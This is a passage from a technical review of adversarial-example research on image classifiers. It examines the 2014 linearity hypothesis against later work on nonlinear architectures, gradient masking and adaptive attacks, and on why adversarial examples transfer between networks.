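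Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiments with different penalties show that curvature matters more as the budget grows. At 8/255, FGSM training reached 46.69% robust accuracy with a penalty on gradient size and 47.58% with the alignment penalty. At 16/255, the gradient-size penalty became unreliable, averaging 13.64% with a standard deviation of 11.2 points over five runs, while the alignment penalty still gave 28.88%.

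A limit on curvature can also turn the one-dimensional example into a guarantee. If the correct class leads by m, the gradient of that lead has Euclidean length G, and the gradient changes by at most K per unit of distance, then no perturbation of length r can change the label as long as

m > G × r + ½ × K × r²

With K = 0, this is the familiar condition for linear classifiers, which Pal and Vidal extend to networks with a locally flat boundary. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) computes bounds on the curvature of whole networks and penalises them during training. The bound is simplest when no layer can increase the distance between two inputs, because it is then a sum of one term per layer. But that restriction also limits the network's slope, so even here slope and curvature decrease together.

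The evidence therefore contradicts the claim that networks would be safer if they were less linear near the data, at least for the kinds of nonlinearity that ordinary and one-step training produce. It is still consistent with a narrower version of the 2014 hypothesis, in which the damage comes from gradients that stay large and keep roughly the same direction over the attacker's whole step.

It also reveals little about the fourth case in the table, a network whose response levels off around each image. Goodfellow and colleagues had suggested that deep networks could in principle resist attacks this way. All three penalties discourage bends of either kind, so they would tend to remove protective bends along with harmful ones.

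## Whether less linear architectures resist attack

Goodfellow and colleagues predicted in 2014 that more nonlinear models could be much harder to fool. Researchers have since built several such models, and most did well in their first tests. But most of their apparent robustness disappeared when other groups attacked them with better methods.

Some models have high accuracy under attack because of gradient masking rather than true robustness. Others still make errors under attack but with low confidence, which is useful only if a system can ignore low-confidence answers.

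### Radial basis function networks

A linear unit responds more strongly the further an input lies in some direction. A radial basis function (RBF) unit stores a template and responds only to inputs close to it. In its simplest form, it gives its class the probability

exp(−b × (distance from the input to the template)²)

where b sets how quickly the response fades.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested an RBF network with no hidden layers on MNIST. Its error rate under FGSM at ε = 0.25 was 55.4%, but its average confidence in the wrong answers was only 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean images. It also made no errors on random noise, whereas the maxout network made errors almost every time.

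An example shows why confidence can fall sharply while errors remain common. Suppose b is 0.5 and the templates for classes A and B are 4 apart. An image on the line between them, 1 from A's template and 3 from B's, has a 61% probability of A and a 1% probability of B. If an attacker moves it 1.1 towards B's template, the label changes to B, but B's probability is only 16%. FGSM changes every pixel, so it usually also moves the image sideways, away from both templates. An additional sideways move of 2 would reduce B's probability to about 2%.

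The label in this example depends only on which template is closer. If every unit has the same b, the boundary between two templates is flat, as in Tanay and Griffin's nearest centroid classifier. An RBF network can therefore have very nonlinear confidence and still assign the same labels as a linear classifier.

Part of the difference in confidence may also come from the output layer. Ten probabilities that add up to 1 can't all be below 10%, so the RBF network must have scored each class separately to have a confidence of 1.2%. When Goodfellow and colleagues had the maxout network score each class separately too, its error rate on noise fell from 98.35% to 68%.

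A system could catch most of the RBF network's mistakes by rejecting answers below a confidence threshold such as 50%. But it would probably reject many clean digits too, because average confidence on them was only 60.6%. An attacker could also aim for high confidence in a wrong class, which FGSM doesn't do. This would require moving the image close to a wrong template, and if the templates resemble real digits, the image would start to look like the wrong digit. Rejecting low-confidence answers might then protect the system, but the 2014 paper doesn't report such an attack.

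The adversarially trained maxout network, by contrast, made far fewer errors on FGSM examples, but its average confidence in those errors was 81.4%.

RBF units generalise poorly, because a digit that is slightly shifted or tilted can be far from its template. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore tried various models with quadratic units, including deep RBF networks. Every model whose response dropped steeply enough to resist attack had a high error rate on its training images.

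### Saturating networks

In *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, Nayebi and Ganguli (2017) based their defense on biological neurons. Switch-like mechanisms in a neuron's branches limit the number of inputs the neuron can add up linearly to somewhere between 10 and 100. To imitate this, they added a training penalty that pushes each unit into a flat part of its activation function, where small changes in its input have almost no effect. A sigmoid is flat where its output is near 0 or 1, and a ReLU is flat where its output is 0.

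These are the accuracies they report on MNIST under FGSM at ε = 0.25:

| Training | Sigmoid network | ReLU network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 0.41% | 5.62% |
| On FGSM examples | 81.71% | 91.04% | 83.83% |
| With saturation penalty | 94.43% | 94.59% | 98.45% |

The saturated networks had never seen an adversarial example, and their accuracy on clean images was between 95.24% and 99.33%.

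Within weeks, Brendel and Bethge (2017) showed in *Comment on "Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks"* that the cause was probably rounding. They trained their own saturated networks and found that, for 97.9% of images, every value in the sigmoid network's gradient was exactly zero, so FGSM left those images unchanged.

The slope of a sigmoid with output s is s(1 − s). At an input of 20, s is so close to 1 that standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to exactly 1, and the computed slope is zero. Dividing the input by 4 lowers s only to 0.993, but raises the computed slope to 0.0066. Brendel and Bethge computed the gradient this way, then applied the resulting perturbation to the original saturated network. Its accuracy fell from 96.6% under plain FGSM to 1.7%. A similar change to the last layer of a ReLU network reduced its accuracy from 98.0% to 8.4%. They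 didn't have the code for Nayebi and Ganguli's networks, so they could not be certain that those networks would fail in the same way.

Saturation can hide a gradient without moving the decision boundary. If a logistic regression model's weights and constant term are all multiplied by 1,000, its probabilities become almost exactly 0 or 1 and its gradient rounds to zero for most images. But every predicted label stays the same, so the perturbations that fooled the original model still work. A flat response protects an image only if it extends at least as far as the perturbation budget, and the saturation penalty doesn't control that distance.

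Nayebi and Ganguli also argue that a weight distribution with a few very large values, like that of their saturated networks, can protect even a linear classifier. This part of their account therefore doesn't depend on nonlinearity, and it fits the earlier result that sparse weights limit the damage from max-norm attacks.

### Dense associative memories

A dense associative memory classifies an image by comparing it with stored patterns, called memories, and giving far more influence to the best matches. Krotov and Hopfield (2017), in *Dense Associative Memory is Robust to Adversarial Inputs*, trained such models on MNIST with 2,000 memories each. The model takes the dot product, a, of the image with each memory. If c is the memory's weight for some class, its vote for that class is roughly

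(a + c)ⁿ − (a − c)ⁿ

where either bracket counts as zero if it is negative. For n = 2 and a well-matching memory, this simplifies to 4ac, which is linear in a, so the model is essentially a ReLU network with one hidden layer. For larger n, the vote grows roughly as a to the power n − 1. A memory that matches 10% better than another then has about 1.1 times the influence at n = 2, but about 16 times at n = 30. At high powers, most memories came to resemble whole digits, whereas at low powers each was a feature shared by several digits. Test error was similar, at 1.51% for n = 2 and 1.80% for n = 30.

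Krotov and Hopfield gradually changed each test image towards the model's second-choice class, stopping just after the label changed. For n = 2 and n = 3, the result looked like the original digit with faint speckles. For n = 30, it looked like a blend of two digits. The n = 30 model correctly classified 97% of the images made to fool models with low n. On noise-like images that the n = 2 model labelled with 98.5% confidence, the n = 30 model's confidence was about 10%, the lowest possible with ten classes.

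The blended digits are the best evidence here for true robustness, since a person might not consider them misclassified. But the paper doesn't measure accuracy within a fixed perturbation budget. The gradual attack continued until the label changed, so it fooled the n = 30 model, like the others, on about 99% of images. Following the gradient may also miss a much shorter route to an error, especially with powers this high. *Prototype Analysis in Hopfield Networks with Hebbian Learning* (2024) still listed the link between higher powers and adversarial resistance as a topic for future work.

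Krotov and Hopfield broadly agreed with the 2014 explanation, but their control experiment complicates it. Replacing the ReLUs in ordinary networks with high-power activation functions helped against adversarial examples, but less than the full associative memory did. They concluded that a more nonlinear activation function isn't enough.

### Thermometer encoding

Goodfellow later helped develop a defence aimed at linearity. In *Thermometer Encoding*, Buckman, Roy and colleagues (2018) replaced each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, a brightness of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. An ordinary first layer multiplies a pixel by a single weight, so it responds linearly to brightness. With the encoding, each level has its own weight, so the response can rise or fall by a different amount at each level.

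The staircase doesn't necessarily reduce an attacker's gain. Suppose a network would give a pixel weight w without the encoding, and gives each of the ten levels 0.1w with it. If the attacker can change brightness by 0.031, a pixel of random brightness has a 31% chance of being close enough to the next threshold to be pushed over it, which adds 0.1w to the sum. The average gain per pixel is 0.31 × 0.1w = 0.031w, the same as without the encoding. Over thousands of pixels, the total gain is therefore about the same too, even though the slope is zero at almost every point.

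Buckman and colleagues reported that the encoding raised the best accuracy under the strongest known white-box attack, which has full access to the network, from 50.00% to 79.16% on CIFAR-10 and from 93.20% to 94.30% on MNIST. They presented evidence that the encoding made decision boundaries more nonlinear. Because ordinary gradients can't pass through the encoding, they designed their own attack for it.

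Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, used a stronger one. They ran the real encoding when computing the network's output, but replaced each step with a ramp when computing the gradient. The results on CIFAR-10 at a max-norm budget of 0.031 were as follows:

| Network | Accuracy under the original attack | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|
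| Encoding, ordinary training | 50% | 0% |
| Encoding, adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| Adversarial training without encoding | – | 47% |

The encoding therefore gave no protection by itself, and the combined defence was less robust than adversarial training alone. Athalye and colleagues explain that the network had trained against a weak attack and so had not learned to withstand a stronger one.

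The original results already suggested masked gradients. Adversarial examples made for another network lowered the combined defence's accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack, which uses more information and should do better, left it at 80%. Athalye and colleagues list other signs, such as one-step attacks that beat iterative ones, random searches that find errors gradient attacks miss, and attacks that fail even when the perturbation can be any size. They studied nine defences from a 2018 machine learning conference and found masked gradients in seven. They defeated six of those seven completely and one partially.

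### Winner-take-all activations

*Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All* (Xiao, Zhong and Zheng, 2019) introduced an activation function that deliberately makes the gradient unreliable. It keeps the k largest outputs of a layer and sets the rest to zero. If a layer's outputs are 3.00, 2.00, 1.99 and 0.50 and k is 2, the next layer receives 3.00, 2.00, 0 and 0. Raising the third output by 0.02 changes this to 3.00, 0, 2.01 and 0. A tiny change in the input can therefore make the network's output jump.

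A winner-take-all network is still piecewise linear, but its pieces don't join at their edges as they do in a ReLU network. Xiao and colleagues prove that in a wide enough layer with random weights, even a small perturbation almost always changes which outputs win. They hoped to make adversarial examples hard to find, without eliminating them. In all their white-box tests, winner-take-all networks were more robust than ReLU networks.

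In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues attacked this defence and twelve other published ones, and reduced the accuracy of all thirteen well below the original claims. According to *Beware the Black-Box* (2020), their attack on winner-take-all networks used 400 PGD steps and an averaging technique to estimate the gradient better. Averaging over many nearby points can reveal a function's overall slope even when the function jumps constantly, much as small bends can cancel out in a ReLU network.

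Tramèr and colleagues also found that many defences combined with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone, as with thermometer encoding. They attribute this to training against an attack too weak to find adversarial examples reliably, and they include winner-take-all networks among their examples. They don't rule out that some version of these techniques could help, but a stronger test would have to show it.

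### Decision trees and nearest neighbours

Decision trees are among the oldest classifiers, and they are very nonlinear but still easy to fool. A tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a certain pixel is brighter than 0.5. Raising that pixel from 0.49 to 0.51 sends the image down a different branch, which may end in a different label. If reaching a different label requires changing ten pixels, an attacker with a max-norm budget can change them all at once, because only the largest change counts towards the budget. The dot-product argument doesn't explain these adversarial examples, because a tree doesn't add up small effects from many pixels.

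A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each image the label of the most similar training image. Krotov and Hopfield list this method among those with problems similar to those of deep networks. The boundary between any two training images is flat and lies halfway between them, so the dot-product argument does apply to each flat piece of the classifier's boundary.

For example, suppose an MNIST digit is 6 away from its nearest training image and 8 away from the nearest image of another class. Suppose also that these two training images differ on 100 pixels, each of which is black in one and white in the other. Changing each of those pixels by 0.14 towards the wrong class makes the digit equally close to both, and a slightly larger change makes it closer to the wrong one. The budget in the 2014 tests was 0.25. (Another training image of the correct class might become the nearest along the way,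 in which case the attacker would need to go further.)

The attacker doesn't need a gradient from the target model either. Goodfellow (2017) describes in lecture slides how to attack a model that may have no gradient, by training a differentiable substitute and using the adversarial examples that fool the substitute against the target.

### Kolmogorov-Arnold networks

A Kolmogorov-Arnold network (KAN) replaces each weight in an ordinary network with a learned curve. A unit with n inputs computes

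φ₁(x₁) + φ₂(x₂) + … + φₙ(xₙ)

where each φ is a separate curve, usually a spline made of short polynomial pieces. KANs are a useful test of the linearity hypothesis because every connection can be nonlinear, but each unit still adds up the results. An attacker can choose the best change for each input separately, and the gains accumulate just as they do in a linear unit. If each of 784 curves can rise by 0.01 within the budget, the sum rises by 7.84. The 2014 argument therefore requires the effects of different inputs to add up, but each effect need not follow a straight line.

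Alter, Lapid and Sipper (2024), in *On the Robustness of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, compared KANs with ordinary networks of similar size. They thought that splitting a function into simple curves might make it smoother and so harder to attack. They trained small, medium and large versions and tested them at a max-norm budget of 32/255 on greyscale images and 8/255 on colour ones. Accuracy under AutoAttack was as follows for the convolutional versions:

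| Dataset | KANs | Ordinary networks |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.13% to 18.89% | 0% to 0.02% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0% | 0% |
| SVHN | 0% to 0.06% | 0% to 0.03% |
| ImageNet subset | 0% to 0.80% | 0% to 0.60% |

The MNIST result may reflect real robustness, since AutoAttack doesn't rely only on gradients, but it didn't carry over to colour images. Fully connected KANs scored 0% under AutoAttack on all three greyscale datasets, while ordinary fully connected networks scored up to 0.90%.

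Alter and colleagues conclude that large KANs are markedly more robust, but much of the support comes from weaker attacks. On MNIST, the large fully connected KAN had 37.83% accuracy under FGSM, compared with 9.57% for the ordinary network. Under PGD, the KAN did worse, with 1.64% against 4.78%. An attack that estimates gradients using only the model's outputs reduced the KAN's accuracy to zero, so it was more effective than PGD, which uses the real gradients. Athalye and colleagues describe this as one sign of masked gradients, though the difference here is small.

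In August 2026, Meymani and Razavi-Far (2026), in *KAN-Robust-Bench*, tested three newer image classifiers that combine KAN layers with other components. The FGSM budget in this table is 0.03 and the PGD budget is 8/255, which is almost the same:

| Dataset and network | Clean images | FGSM | PGD, 50 steps | PGD, 50 steps, after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, KAN-Mixers | 76.17% | 25.64% | 7.60% | 41.38% |
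| CIFAR-10, KANICE | 85.09% | 36.42% | 6.31% | 37.99% |
| CIFAR-10, PoolKANNeXt | 85.82% | 18.96% | 2.36% | 54.61% |
| SVHN, KAN-Mixers | 94.51% | 48.19% | 24.89% | 68.90% |
| SVHN, KANICE | 93.39% | 62.35% | 37.88% | 51.00% |
| SVHN, PoolKANNeXt | 92.62% | 28.78% | 11.86% | 63.03% |

The CIFAR-10 results after ordinary training resemble those of ordinary networks. The wide residual network that Mądry and colleagues tested in 2017 had 32.7% accuracy under FGSM and 3.5% under PGD. The SVHN results look better, but KAN layers alone are unlikely to be the reason, because Alter and colleagues' convolutional KANs scored at most 0.09% under PGD on the same dataset at the same budget. The benchmark includes neither ordinary networks nor AutoAttack, so it can't show whether the reason is true robustness, the other components or masked gradients. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised accuracy under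 PGD by 32 to 52 percentage points, while the three architectures differed by about 5 points after ordinary training. On SVHN, the gain ranged from 13 points for KANICE to 51 for PoolKANNeXt, and the architectures differed by 26 points after ordinary training.

Meymani and Razavi-Far review earlier comparisons of KANs with ordinary networks, whose results were mixed. In one MNIST study, a KAN was more vulnerable than an ordinary network to both FGSM and PGD. In another, the ordinary network did best under FGSM, while two KAN variants did best under PGD. On traffic signs, plain KANs were generally less robust than ordinary networks, but KAN-Mixer was generally more robust than its ordinary counterpart. In a time series study, KANs were more robust under PGD.

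### Interactions between inputs

KANs can apply a separate nonlinear function to each input, but a network can also be nonlinear because the effect of one input depends on others, as in a product of two pixel values. A linear function has no such interactions. The order of an interaction is roughly the number of inputs involved.

*The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compared networks that relied mainly on low-, middle- or high-order interactions, on two tabular datasets under max-norm PGD attacks. The high-order networks were the most vulnerable, while the low-order networks were the most robust and did better than normally trained ones in every setting. If higher-order interactions count as greater nonlinearity, this is the opposite of the 2014 prediction. But tabular data have far fewer inputs than photographs, so the result may not apply to images.

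Fawzi and colleagues found that quadratic classifiers, which rely on some of the lowest-order interactions, were more robust than linear ones on MNIST digits but not on CIFAR-10 photographs. The type of nonlinearity and its suitability for the task seem to matter more than the amount.

### Ease of training and resistance

Goodfellow and colleagues claim that models which are easy to optimise are also easy to perturb, and they attribute both properties to linearity. If they are right, better training methods could make it possible to use nonlinear models that resist attack.

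The main evidence for the trade-off is weak. It comes from deep RBF networks, which one group of researchers could not train well with the methods of 2014. A network that can't fit its training images doesn't show whether a well-trained version would be both accurate and robust.

Winner-take-all networks can be easy to train yet hard to attack with a plain gradient method, because training follows the gradient with respect to the weights, while an attack follows the gradient with respect to the input. Xiao and colleagues argue that jumps in the network's output are dense as the input changes but sparse as the weights change, because a network has far more weights than inputs. They trained these networks without difficulty, although training was slow when fewer than about a fifth of the outputs stayed active. Better attacks still fooled the networks, so these results don't contradict the claim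 that easily trained models are easy to fool.

Being harder to train doesn't make a model safer either. Meymani and Razavi-Far note that KANs generally take much longer to train than ordinary networks, but on CIFAR-10 KANs are about as easy to fool. Dense associative memories with high powers are the most promising exception among the models here, because Krotov and Hopfield trained them by ordinary backpropagation with little loss of accuracy. Their robustness still needs testing against strong attacks at fixed budgets, on images harder than MNIST digits.

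The most reliable gains in robustness have come from adversarial training, which changes the training data and keeps architectures that are easy to optimise. It takes more computation and lowers accuracy on clean images because the network must classify every perturbed image correctly, and giving up near-linear units has not avoided these drawbacks.

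## Whether a shared linear part explains transfer between models

An adversarial example made for one network often fools another with a different architecture or different training images, and the two networks often give it the same wrong label. Extreme nonlinearity or overfitting does not easily explain this, since two overfitted networks have no obvious reason to make the same mistakes. Goodfellow and colleagues called transfer the most intriguing fact about adversarial examples and presented the linearity hypothesis as the first explanation for it.

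If networks are nearly linear, their adversarial examples fill broad regions instead of small pockets, so the regions of two networks are likely to overlap. To explain why networks also agree on the wrong label, Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that they all resemble a linear classifier trained on the same images. That classifier learns roughly the same weights from different samples of the data because it generalises. A perturbation aligned with those weights would push every network towards the same wrong class.

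### The 2014 test

Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial examples for a deep maxout network, then gave them to two shallow models, softmax regression and an RBF network. They counted how often two models chose the same wrong class:

| Models compared | Same class, among examples that fooled the maxout network | Same class, when both models erred |
|---|---|---|
| Maxout and softmax regression | 54.6% | 84.6% |
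| Maxout and RBF | 16.0% | 54.3% |
| Softmax regression and RBF | – | 53.6% |

They note that the first column mostly reflects how often each shallow model made any mistake. Dividing the first column by the second gives those error rates, about 65% for softmax regression, the linear model, and 29% for the RBF network. The second column is the fairer comparison, and in it the linear model agreed with the maxout network much more often than the RBF network did.

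Even the second column doesn't fully correct for the difference in accuracy, because the two shallow models may err for different reasons. Suppose the attack causes 60% of a model's mistakes, and the model gives the same class as the maxout network on 85% of those. It would make the other 40% on clean digits too, and on those it matches the maxout network only 10% of the time. Its overall agreement would be 0.6 × 85% + 0.4 × 10% = 55%, about the RBF network's figure, even though it responds to the attack just as softmax regression does. Counting only digits that both models classify correctly before the attack would remove this problem.

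Two models can also make the same mistakes because some classes look alike. A handwritten 4 looks more like a 9 than a 0, so any two reasonably accurate classifiers that misclassify it will tend to choose 9. Goodfellow and colleagues took the RBF network's 53.6% agreement with softmax regression as a sign that the RBF network also has a strong linear component, but similar-looking digits could explain that figure too. They called linear behaviour a major cause of transfer but said it does not explain every shared mistake.

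### A direction that works on every linear classifier

Two linear classifiers can separate the same data with very different weights, so it isn't obvious that one direction should fool both. Charles, Rosenberg and Papailiopoulos (2018), in *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions*, proved that such a direction exists. Let w* be the weight vector of the boundary with the widest margin. A standard result expresses it as a weighted sum of the training inputs:

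w* = α₁y₁x₁ + … + αₙyₙxₙ

Here yᵢ is 1 or −1 depending on the class of xᵢ, no αᵢ is negative, and the products αᵢyᵢ add up to zero. For any other linear classifier, with weights w and constant b, it follows that

w · w* = α₁y₁(w · x₁ + b) + … + αₙyₙ(w · xₙ + b)

The constant b makes no difference, because the αᵢyᵢ add up to zero. If the classifier labels every training input correctly, each yᵢ(w · xᵢ + b) is positive, and so is the sum. Moving an input of the positive class against w* therefore lowers its score under every such classifier, and a long enough step changes its label. Charles and colleagues also show that a single direction will probably still fool two classifiers trained on separate samples of the same data for a large share of the inputs, provided each classifier is confidently right on most of its own sample.

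The theorem doesn't limit the length of the step, so it establishes a shared direction but not a small shared perturbation. Its extension to networks covers only two-layer ReLU networks whose output weights are never negative, and only inputs from one of the two classes. The direction that fools these networks also fools linear classifiers, but the linear direction w* may not fool the networks.

### Single perturbations that fool a network on most images

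In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) found perturbations that each change an ImageNet network's label for most photographs. Their algorithm starts with no perturbation and goes through a set of images. Whenever the current perturbation leaves an image's label unchanged, it adds the smallest extra change that changes the label, then brings the total back within a size limit. With 10,000 images and a max-norm limit of 10/255, the resulting perturbations changed the labels of 77.8% to 93.7% of new images, depending on the network. On CaffeNet, a perturbation with a limited Euclidean length changed 85% of labels, while random noise of the same length changed 10%.

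The perturbations also worked across networks, though less well. The perturbation made for VGG-19 changed at least 53.6% of the labels assigned by each of the five other networks. The one made for GoogLeNet changed between 39.2% and 46.2%.

If the class scores were exactly linear, adding a fixed perturbation v to any image would raise the score of class k by the same amount, wₖ · v. All kinds of images would then move towards the few classes with the largest increases. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues observed a similar pattern with GoogLeNet, where the perturbation sent most images to a few dominant labels, but they suggest this happens because those labels occupy large regions of image space.

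But there is more than one universal direction. Going through the images in different orders produced five perturbations for GoogLeNet, and the cosine similarity between any two was at most 0.1. Training the VGG-F network on ten universal perturbations only reduced the success rate of a newly computed one from 93.7% to 76.2%, and repeating the process didn't help further.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found the smallest perturbation for each of many images to see what these perturbations had in common. Each is perpendicular to the nearby decision boundary. For a two-class linear classifier, they would all lie along one line. For CaffeNet, most lay close to a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the image. A random perturbation from a 100-dimensional subspace of this kind changed 38% of labels, nearly four times as many as ordinary noise. This regularity is much weaker than a single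 shared direction, but it doesn't rule out linear scores. In a linear classifier with 1,000 classes, the boundary between classes a and b is perpendicular to wₐ − w_b, and these differences can span up to 999 dimensions.

### How many orthogonal directions transfer

Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) counted the mutually perpendicular directions that fool a network on the same image in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*. Suppose a step of length r along the gradient is just enough to change the label, and steps can be at most ε long. To first order, a step of length ε in any direction whose cosine with the gradient is at least r/ε also changes the label. The squared cosines between one vector and a set of mutually perpendicular directions add up to at most 1, so at most (ε/r)² such directions can work, or 25 if r is 1 and ε is 5.

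Tramèr and colleagues constructed such directions for one MNIST network and tried them on another, with a Euclidean budget of 5. They also tried random perturbations from the space that the directions span:

| Networks | Directions that fooled the source | Directions that also fooled the target | Random perturbations: source fooled | Random perturbations: target fooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 44.28 | 24.87 | 99% | 89% |
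| Convolutional | 15.18 | 2.24 | 80% | 63% |

They take the large number of directions as further evidence that networks behave too linearly. But the construction derives all 25 shared directions from one gradient, so they needn't be 25 separate weaknesses. If the models shared that gradient, that would be enough to make all the directions transfer. The perturbation budget is also large, at about half the norm of a typical digit image. The convolutional networks, which are closer to the image classifiers in use, shared far fewer directions.

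Their measurements of decision boundaries support the 2014 explanation more directly. They compared logistic regression, a support vector machine and a neural network on MNIST, moving from each test image towards an adversarial example, towards the nearest image of another class, or in a random direction. For most pairs of models, the two boundaries were closer to each other than to the image. For two neural networks, for example, the boundaries were on average 0.32 apart in the adversarial direction, while the first network's boundary was 1.64 from the image. A perturbation that goes slightly past one boundary will therefore usually cross the other.

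They also fooled several models with a perturbation that didn't come from any model. They moved each 3 or 7 a distance of 4 in the direction from the average of its own class to the average of the other. Accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39% for a linear model, from 99.3% to 51% for a quadratic one, from 99.3% to 43% for a fully connected network, and from 99.9% to 76% for a convolutional one. The perturbation leaves a faint trace of the other digit, so Tanay and Griffin's objection to coarse changes on MNIST applies here too. It applies less to Tramèr and colleagues' Android malware data, where the average of a class doesn't correspond to a working program. On that data, changing fewer than 10 of 1,000 features in the same way reduced a linear model's accuracy to 65% and a network's to 72%.

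### Data on which attacks do not transfer

Tramèr and colleagues then built a dataset on which two accurate models are both easy to fool but don't share adversarial examples. On ordinary images of 3s and 7s, a linear and a quadratic model were each more than 98% accurate, and over 60% of attacks on one also fooled the other. The researchers then changed two central pixels in every image, allowing negative values, so that the two pixels had opposite signs in every 3 and the same sign in every 7.

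A linear model can't use this pattern. Let u and v be the two pixel values. The pairs (1, −1) and (−1, 1) occur in 3s, and (1, 1) and (−1, −1) in 7s. If the two pairs in each class are equally common, u and v each average zero for both digits, so no weighted sum of them separates the classes, and the linear model still relies on the pen strokes. A quadratic model can use the product uv, which is always negative for a 3 and positive for a 7.

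An attack on the linear model alters the strokes but doesn't change the sign of uv, so the quadratic model still classifies the input correctly. An attack on the quadratic model reverses the sign of uv, which barely affects the linear model's score. An attacker has to combine the two perturbations to fool both models.

This shows that adversarial examples don't always transfer between two accurate but vulnerable models. It doesn't contradict the 2014 explanation, which attributes transfer to a shared linear part, because the quadratic model no longer relies on that part. But the shared part evidently depends on the data, since the same two kinds of model shared most of their weaknesses before the researchers changed two pixels.

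### Shared features of the data

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas and colleagues explain transfer without relying on linearity. They argue that the data contain non-robust features, which predict the class but which a small perturbation can reverse. Classifiers trained on separate samples of the data will probably learn similar non-robust features, so an attack that changes one of these features can work on every classifier that uses it.

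"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" tested whether adversarial examples transfer because models learn similar features. Five architectures were trained on images perturbed to fool a ResNet-50, each labelled with the class the attack had aimed for. After such training, a network can do well on ordinary test images only if it has learned the features that the attack changed. The architectures that did better on ordinary images were also the ones that the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled more often after ordinary training. Five architectures are few, and some other similarity to the ResNet-50 might explain both results.

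The two explanations overlap, because a linear classifier's weights also come from patterns in the data. They differ on whether the shared patterns have to be linear in the pixels. For example, two quadratic models could share the non-robust feature uv, but a linear model could not. The 2014 results suggest that maxout networks also share something beyond a linear part. Examples made for one maxout network fooled an ensemble of twelve 87.9% of the time. Softmax regression misclassified only about 65% of the examples that fooled a maxout network, although it was more fragile under direct attack. The comparison is rough because the ensemble included the network under attack.

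Other explanations of adversarial examples account for transfer less well. Barati and colleagues attribute adversarial examples to the way training converges, and they concede that this can't explain transfer between architectures.

### Gradient alignment between networks

If a shared linear part causes transfer, the input gradients of different networks should point in similar directions. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, compared five ImageNet networks and found their gradients almost perpendicular, yet 61% to 95% of the adversarial examples made for one network fooled another. They conclude that the 2014 explanation doesn't hold for ImageNet models. They also found that examples that made one network give a wrong label chosen by the attacker almost never made another network give the same label.

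The perturbations Liu and colleagues used were very large, however, with a root-mean-square size of about 23/255, or a Euclidean length of about 35. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' figures for CaffeNet imply that a perturbation computed for that network typically fools it at a length of 0.2. If the scores were linear, a perturbation 170 times as long as necessary would succeed even if its cosine with the target's gradient were only 0.006. Nearly perpendicular gradients therefore don't rule out a small shared linear part. Changes this large may also fool networks by damaging the image. Liu and colleagues found that much smaller perturbations, below 2/255, did not transfer well.

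In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used smaller budgets to avoid counting such damage as transfer. They marked each value in a network's gradient as positive, negative or negligible, then calculated the cosine similarity between different networks' maps of these marks. The similarity was close to zero for four ordinary ImageNet classifiers, including two transformers. PGD examples made for a ResNet-50 fooled the other three only 2.8% of the time on average at 4/255, and 6.2% at 16/255. The universal perturbations of 2016 transferred far better at 10/255, perhaps because an attack that must work on thousands of images relies more on what networks share, or because the older networks were more alike.

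Adversarially trained classifiers had maps with consistently positive similarity, even across architectures. *RobustBlack* (2024) likewise found that robust networks' gradients align better with those of other robust networks than with those of ordinary ones. Attacks on one of Wang and colleagues' robust classifiers fooled the others only 5.8% of the time, but these networks are hard to fool even directly. Transferred attacks succeeded 10% to 32% as often as direct ones. By most measurements, adversarially trained networks are also more linear than ordinary ones. The 2014 explanation may therefore fit adversarially trained networks better than the ordinary networks it was meant for.

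Experiments that change the alignment between models are better evidence of cause and effect. *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* trained eight pairs of small MNIST networks to have parallel gradients and eight pairs to have perpendicular ones. The median transfer rate was about 92% for the parallel pairs and 17% for the perpendicular ones. *Disrupting Adversarial Transferability in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) trained pairs of networks so that one network's internal features had little linear correlation with the other's. This also reduced transfer considerably, though less for large perturbations.

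But attacks can also transfer between models whose gradients aren't aligned at the original image. *FlyHack* (2026) compared 50 models of the fly's visual system with six convolutional networks. Pairs of convolutional networks of the same size had gradients with an average cosine similarity of −0.08, so to first order an attack on one should slightly help the other classify the image correctly. Yet 29% of the attacks just strong enough to fool one network also fooled the other, as did 50% of attacks with a fixed perturbation budget. The fly models' gradients were better aligned, at 0.14, but only 15% of the attacks just strong enough to fool one fly model also fooled another. The figures for convolutional networks come from only three pairs, but they suggest that transfer can depend on how networks respond further along the attack, which the starting gradient doesn't capture.

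Similarity between networks' internal representations is an even less reliable guide to transfer. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*. Suppose a network computes w · φ(x), where φ(x) is its internal representation of the input. For any invertible matrix Q, a second network with representation Q⁻¹φ(x) and weights Qᵀw gives the same output for every input. The two networks therefore share every adversarial example, however different their representations are. But adding the same perturbation directly to both representations will generally affect the two outputs differently. In ten ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different random starts, perturbations of the image transferred well, but perturbations of hidden layers mostly did not.

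This may partly explain why Klause and Bunzel (2025), in *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, found no consistent correlation between the similarity of networks' internal representations and transfer. Most of the attacks they tested also had nearly the same transfer rate on every network, which left little variation for similarity to explain.
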